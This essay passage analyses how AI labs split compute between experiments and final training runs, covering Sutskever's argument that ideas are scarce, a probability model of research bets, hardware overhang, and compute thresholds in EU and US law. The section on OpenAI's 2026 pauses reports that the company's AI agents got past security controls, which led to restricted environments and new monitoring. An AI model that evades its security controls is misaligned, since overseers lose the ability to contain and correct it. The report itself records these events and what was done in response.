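After a breakthrough, experiments can require very little computing power. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) used four A40 chips and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. DeepSeek's early tests had failed on base models several times that size.

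### Sutskever's case that ideas are scarce

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which so far does only research. In November 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI had gone through an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks it is now returning to research, with much bigger computers.

He thinks research can stall for lack of ideas or for lack of the chips and engineering to test them. In the 1990s, people with good ideas had only enough compute for demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He thinks researchers now have far more compute than they need for a convincing demonstration. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped build in 2012, used two chips. The Transformer experiments used no more than 64 chips of that era, and he doesn't think o1 took an exceptional amount of compute either.

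He thinks the field lacks ideas. The success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing, so there are now "more companies than ideas". But he accepts that compute matters for building the best system, especially when every company uses the same paradigm.

Patel objected that people only recognised the Transformer's importance after testing it with more and more compute. He asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer. Sutskever answered that showing a different method works doesn't require the largest possible scale. He also said that SSI's $3 billion goes further than it seems, because larger rivals spend much of their money on serving customers, sales staff and product features. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that OpenAI divides this among many more projects and types of data.

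He has an interest in this argument, since SSI can't outspend OpenAI. His examples are also all successes. Ideas that failed in a small test but would have worked in a large one leave no record, so nobody knows how many there are. But his account fits the two years OpenAI spent on reasoning, when most of its compute was going elsewhere.

The Decoder reports that Sutskever later clarified that scaling will keep improving models, although "something important" will still be missing. His best candidate for what's missing is the ability to generalise. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, and people reliably learn mathematics and programming, which evolution can't have prepared them for. He concludes that a better way of learning exists and says he has ideas about it that he can't discuss publicly. He admits that human neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case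 the successor could need a lot of compute.

### The case that compute speeds discovery

Epoch AI thinks that labs with less compute are unlikely to innovate faster than rivals with more, partly because many ideas need large tests. Past innovations also support this view, since modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

According to a footnote, these inventions may not have needed much compute, and the Transformer clearly didn't. Richer labs can also hire better researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career staff about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. The inventions could therefore be due more to the companies' researchers than to how many chips they had.

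DeepSeek's failed tests are better evidence that compute matters. A lab with only enough compute for experiments on models with 7 billion parameters would probably have concluded that reinforcement learning didn't work. OpenAI's research leaders rank projects and turn some down for lack of chips, which is also some evidence. They seem to have more ideas than they can test, though many of those ideas are presumably improvements to existing methods.

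A lab with plenty of chips may still avoid unusual ideas. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of compute pushes a lab towards risky methods that could save a lot of it, while a frontier lab loses far more when an untested method fails in a very large run. Customers also expect regular improvements to the products they already use. OpenAI's shift towards post-training with GPT-5 shows how quickly a lab will put compute into a method once the gains are clear.

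SemiAnalysis argues that reinforcement learning could be the last new paradigm needed before artificial general intelligence, and expects billions of dollars to go into scaling it. A lab that agreed would have little reason to use spare chips to look for a successor.

### Successors from outside language models

Other researchers expect the successor to replace part of what language models do. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that AI needs an explicit model of how the world works to predict the results of its actions. Brown disagrees. He told Latent Space that language models already develop such a model without anyone designing it, and that it improves as they get bigger. If Brown is right, labs could reach a successor by scaling up their current models, but if LeCun is right, most of their current experiments are on the wrong approach.

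A less radical proposal keeps the language model but lets it reason without words. In Coconut, a system described by Quanta Magazine (2025), the model passes its internal numerical states from one step to the next and writes text only at the end. On a test that required choosing among many options, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a model that reasoned in words, and used about a third as many tokens. On elementary mathematics, it again used a third as many tokens but scored 34%, compared with 43% for the model that reasoned in words.

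Shibo Hao, who worked on Coconut, suspects that it would have done better if it had learned to reason this way from the start instead of being adapted from a standard pretrained model. Testing this would require pretraining a new model, which takes far more compute. If he is right, tests that use little compute can wrongly reject this kind of idea, and a lab with a lot of experiment compute would have a real advantage.

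Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, describes related work that applies the same network repeatedly to its own internal states and corrects the intermediate results during training. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model of May 2025, two such networks take turns before the system answers. The group thinks language is often a poor way to represent intermediate steps, such as the constraints in a Sudoku puzzle.

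### Counting the bets

A small probability model shows how much more experiments could help. Suppose that each unorthodox idea a lab tests has the same chance p of turning out to be a successor, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n ideas succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each bet independently has a 1% chance of success, 50 bets give a 39% chance of at least one success, and 100 bets give 63%. But the bets may share a flaw. For example, they might all assume that a model can learn from text when the successor has to learn from acting in the world. If there is a 50% chance that such a flaw rules out every bet, both figures halve, to 20% and 32%.

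| Chance per bet | 50 bets | 100 bets | 50 bets, family may be barren | 100 bets, family may be barren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 20% | 32% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% | 46% | 50% |

Doubling the number of experiments nearly doubles the chance of finding a successor when that chance is small, but makes little difference when it is already high. The 1% figure is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real value.

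If the number of bets grew only with raw compute, a pretraining stall by itself would barely change these numbers. Ending final training runs would have given OpenAI 11% more experiment compute in 2024, enough to raise the number of bets from 50 to about 55 and the chance of success from 39% to 42%. If every bet needed a near-frontier experiment, the thirtyfold rise in the earlier example would allow 1,500 bets, and the lab would almost certainly find a successor in a fertile family. But with an even chance that the family is barren, it would still fail about half the time.

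Failed bets also make later bets in the same family less likely to succeed. If 100 bets have failed, the chance that the family is barren rises from 50% to 73%, and the chance that any of the next 50 succeeds is only 11%. Even before any bets have failed, spreading them across families helps a little. With 50 bets in each of two unrelated families, the chance of at least one success is 36%, compared with 32% for 100 bets in one family.

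Variety matters more across companies. If five labs each make 50 bets in a fertile family and no two labs make the same bet, the chance that someone succeeds is 92%, but it stays at 39% if they all make the same 50. Sutskever's complaint that everyone does the same thing is therefore serious, and giving every lab more chips wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

The model assumes that a test always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that a test passes 8 of the 10 good ideas in a set of 1,000, but also 5% of the bad ones. About 58 ideas will pass, and only 8 of those will be good. The lab then has to run larger tests on all 58 or decide which results to believe.

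Small experiments on reasoning models have had this problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested models that others had trained with reinforcement learning. One model's reported gains were 10% to 15%, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Two others improved on the 2024 AIME but not significantly on the 2025 AIME. Only one model improved clearly on every benchmark.

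The model also leaves out the diminishing returns to parallel work. Brown thinks the best argument for expecting slow progress is that some experiments have to run in sequence, because if AI models think for three weeks, each evaluation takes at least three weeks.

The model's most important assumption is that the lab has as many ideas as it can test. If researchers come up with 50 unorthodox ideas a year and the lab has the chips to test 50, doubling the chips adds nothing. Agents could supply more ideas to test if they became better at coming up with them.

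### The missing figure

There is no published figure for the share of labs' experiments that test unorthodox ideas. Epoch AI doesn't divide experiment compute by purpose, and OpenAI's accounting categories are too vague to show this share. Dean and Larsen's proposed compute logs would group all R&D together.

The share of experiment compute that goes to unorthodox ideas could matter much more than the total. If unorthodox ideas get 2%, a lab could double their compute by moving another 2% to them, without stalling pretraining. If it relied instead on the extra 11% from ending final runs, it would have to give them nearly a fifth of those chips for the same effect.

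## What the split means for a sudden resumption and for limits on training runs

Labs will probably keep buying chips while they look for a successor paradigm. This would create a *hardware overhang*, which is computing power that a lab already has when a new method arrives and can use for it at once. Normally, each generation of models takes a few times more compute than the last, and users, competitors and regulators have a year or so to adjust. With an overhang, several of these increases happen together, because labs don't have to wait for new data centres.

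The size of the jump depends on the gap between the largest run a lab could do and the largest it has done. In the earlier example, a lab's R&D compute triples every year while its final run stays the same size, so a year's R&D compute grows from 10 to 90 times the size of the final run in two years. If large runs became worthwhile again, the lab could make up two years of missed growth at once.

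The chips a frontier lab could add to a final training run are already running experiments, so the size of the overhang depends on how easily the lab could take them off that work.

### Whether busy chips count as a reserve

A lab can interrupt its own experiments more easily than it can cut off paying customers, and although it loses the results of those experiments, it still has the chips.

According to Denain and Wu, final training runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. If OpenAI had put all of that year's R&D compute into one new method, the method would have had about ten times the compute of the year's final runs combined, without OpenAI buying more chips. The same calculation gives eight times for Z.ai and a little over four times for MiniMax. If OpenAI's final runs took a fifth of its R&D compute, the top of the plausible range, its multiple falls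 to five.

These shares measure spending, and experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do. That doesn't shrink the multiple, because a chip moved from an experiment to a final run becomes busier. Ten times the chip time gives ten times the operations if the new method uses chips as efficiently as pretraining, at 23% utilization, but only a little over four times if it uses them as poorly as reinforcement learning, at about 10%.

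A new method would also need tests, and no lab wants to wait a year for one run to finish. In the table, last year's final runs equal 1 unit of compute and a year's R&D compute equals 10. The test sizes come from the illustrative ladder.

| How the lab uses a year of R&D compute | Size of the new final run |
|---|---|
| Everything goes into the run | 10 |
| One derisking run at half size, then the run | 6.7 |
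| Three derisking runs at half size, then the run | 4 |
| The run takes four months, and tests fill the other eight | 3.3 |
| All the tests in the ladder, growing in proportion to the run | 1.5 |

A lab that had to test the new method as thoroughly as the old one could make its final run only 50% larger, even if it stopped producing synthetic data. But a lab that knew from a rival's release that the method worked could skip many of the tests, so the second lab to use a method could increase the size of its final run by more than the first.

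A lab may not be able to use all its experiment chips in one pretraining run, because the chips in such a run exchange data constantly over fast links, while experiments can run wherever the lab has rented space. Even with every R&D chip in one place, OpenAI's largest possible run in 2024 would have had only a little over twice as many chips as GPT-4.5's. Barnett mentions that methods for training a single model on machines that are far apart, such as DiLoCo, could be a problem for rules about large runs. These methods would also make scattered chips more useful in an overhang.

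After GPT-4, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. At that rate, doubling the chips in a run of the same length equals about five months of growth, and a tenfold increase equals about 17 months. The first run with a new method would probably be closer to a doubling, and the rest of the increase would follow as the lab finished its tests and brought more sites into use.

### Why steady experimentation might leave less to jump

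Experiments produce improvements that reach users gradually through new models, so the model before the jump is already better than it would have been if the chips had stood idle. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If that continued through a two-year stall, customers would have a ninefold gain in efficiency before any new method arrived.

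A lab that runs many experiments is also more likely to notice a new method while it is still weak and scale it up in stages. Reasoning models developed roughly this way. OpenAI's chips were in use throughout, and the public saw each stage, from models that worked for seconds to systems that work for days.

But the same history shows how fast a lab can scale a method when it already has the chips. Labs could probably increase post-training compute much faster than training runs had been growing, and the early steps looked small only because post-training started with so little compute. If a later method barely worked below the scale of the largest models, labs would have no small improvements to release along the way.

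Some improvements also appear only in large models, so during a stall a lab could run thousands of small tests without seeing them, then get several at once in its first big run.

Steady experimentation therefore probably makes a new method less surprising, at least inside the lab, but it does much less to slow the scaling that follows.

### What the legal thresholds count

Most laws on advanced AI apply different rules depending on how much compute went into a single model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer may still train the model but takes on extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

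Under *Recital 111* of the Act, on the European Commission's website, the total includes all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Read broadly, this could include experiments, since a lab runs a hyperparameter sweep to get a better model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) seem narrower. According to PPC Land's summary, developers count the compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. On this reading, compute used to generate synthetic data counts, but experiments such as sweeps and derisking runs don't, and neither do discarded runs, because they don't change the released model's parameters.

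Including synthetic data could make a big difference. The final runs for Ai2's Olmo 3 took about 11% of the project's chip-hours. Adding the chip-hours that generated synthetic data brings the share to 48%. The share of operations is lower than that, because the chips that generated the data were weaker.

The Act also has an exception for unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*, leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A lab could therefore train a very large model for its own research without meeting the definition.

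California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but doesn't mention synthetic data or separate experiments. A model can qualify even if the lab never releases it. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

All three laws leave out most of a lab's experiments. OpenAI's experiment compute in 2024 cost roughly $4.5 billion. Even at half the utilization assumed for a final run, that would pay for about 10^27 FLOP, enough for 100 runs just under the European threshold. Every frontier lab probably trains at least one model above the thresholds, so the laws still apply to the right companies.

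In August 2026, OpenAI called for a change to SB 53 that would narrow the gap. According to *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter from its policy staff, the company wants the law to require both monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

Legislators have a practical reason to base limits on a model's training compute, which is easier to check than a lab's total compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method starts from the chips and how long they ran. It could also measure experiments, but only if regulators had records for all of a lab's chips. The parameter-based method starts from one finished model, so it can't measure experiments. The report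 also discusses how hard it is to verify training runs, including undeclared ones.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 after its AI agents got past security controls. These pauses were voluntary, but they show what a lab does with its compute when it has to stop only some of its runs.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs used to execute code, then restored it with more restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that other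 research and work on customer products also went on.

On 7 August, OpenAI separately required Astra to run in more secure environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, according to OpenAI's September report on research acceleration. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

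Those percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the chips in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. The total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that compute under new restrictions "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" within its research.

These data come from the company itself and cover only one week of reinforcement learning. They are still the best public evidence of how quickly a lab can move its chips, and they support counting chips already in use as a reserve. But moving chips between reinforcement learning jobs is much easier than assembling one enormous run, so the data are weak evidence of whether OpenAI could manage anything close to a tenfold jump.

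OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, while the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI decided which runs could resume based on whether they met its new safety and security requirements. Under a rule based only on FLOP, the large run would have been the greater concern.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), so the pause affected experiments on those models as well as their training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training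 after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had by then barred internet access and used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its restricted environments.

Both pauses were too short to build up much of an overhang. If a lab's compute triples each year, it grows by about 4% in two weeks. A year-long pause on large runs would build up a larger overhang, particularly if the lab could keep improving its methods on smaller models.

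### Proposals that would cover experiments

Barnett describes two kinds of cap that would apply to everything a lab does. A FLOP cap limits how many operations a company or researcher can run in a given period, for example 10^21 a month. Governments could enforce it by allocating time on central cloud computers, or through counters built into the chips. A hardware cap limits how many chips each may own and use, for example five H100s, and would include a central registry and a way to verify each chip's location.

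These examples are extremely strict. At 25% utilization, 1.5 H100s would use 10^21 FLOP in a month, and OpenAI had about a million times as many at the end of 2025. But even strict caps would have allowed about half of the published innovations in Barnett's catalogue, so the paper recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks.

Sastry and colleagues list milder options, though they disagree about which are desirable. Cloud companies and developers could report their use of training compute, or regulators could monitor workloads with techniques that protect privacy. Another option is to physically limit how fast chips can exchange data. Chips with slow connections could still run most small tests separately, but they couldn't easily train a very large model together, so the limit would affect near-frontier experiments as well as final training runs.

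The main objection to capping all R&D compute is that a cap would hold back useful and protective work along with dangerous work. Barnett accepts that caps would delay the benefits of AI as well as the risks, but thinks some delay is probably worth it.

A simple FLOP cap would also give a lab a reason to do less safety work, because it would count the compute for that work against the lab's allowance. At OpenAI, most of the compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. The company also estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

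An exemption for safety research would help only if someone could check what each job was for, and such checks could expose many of a lab's most valuable secrets, which are contained in its experiments. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could leak commercial information, threaten personal privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing from the rules. For a frontier lab, that exclusion would have to depend on the company's total compute, because a rule that exempted every small job would also exempt thousands of the lab's tests.
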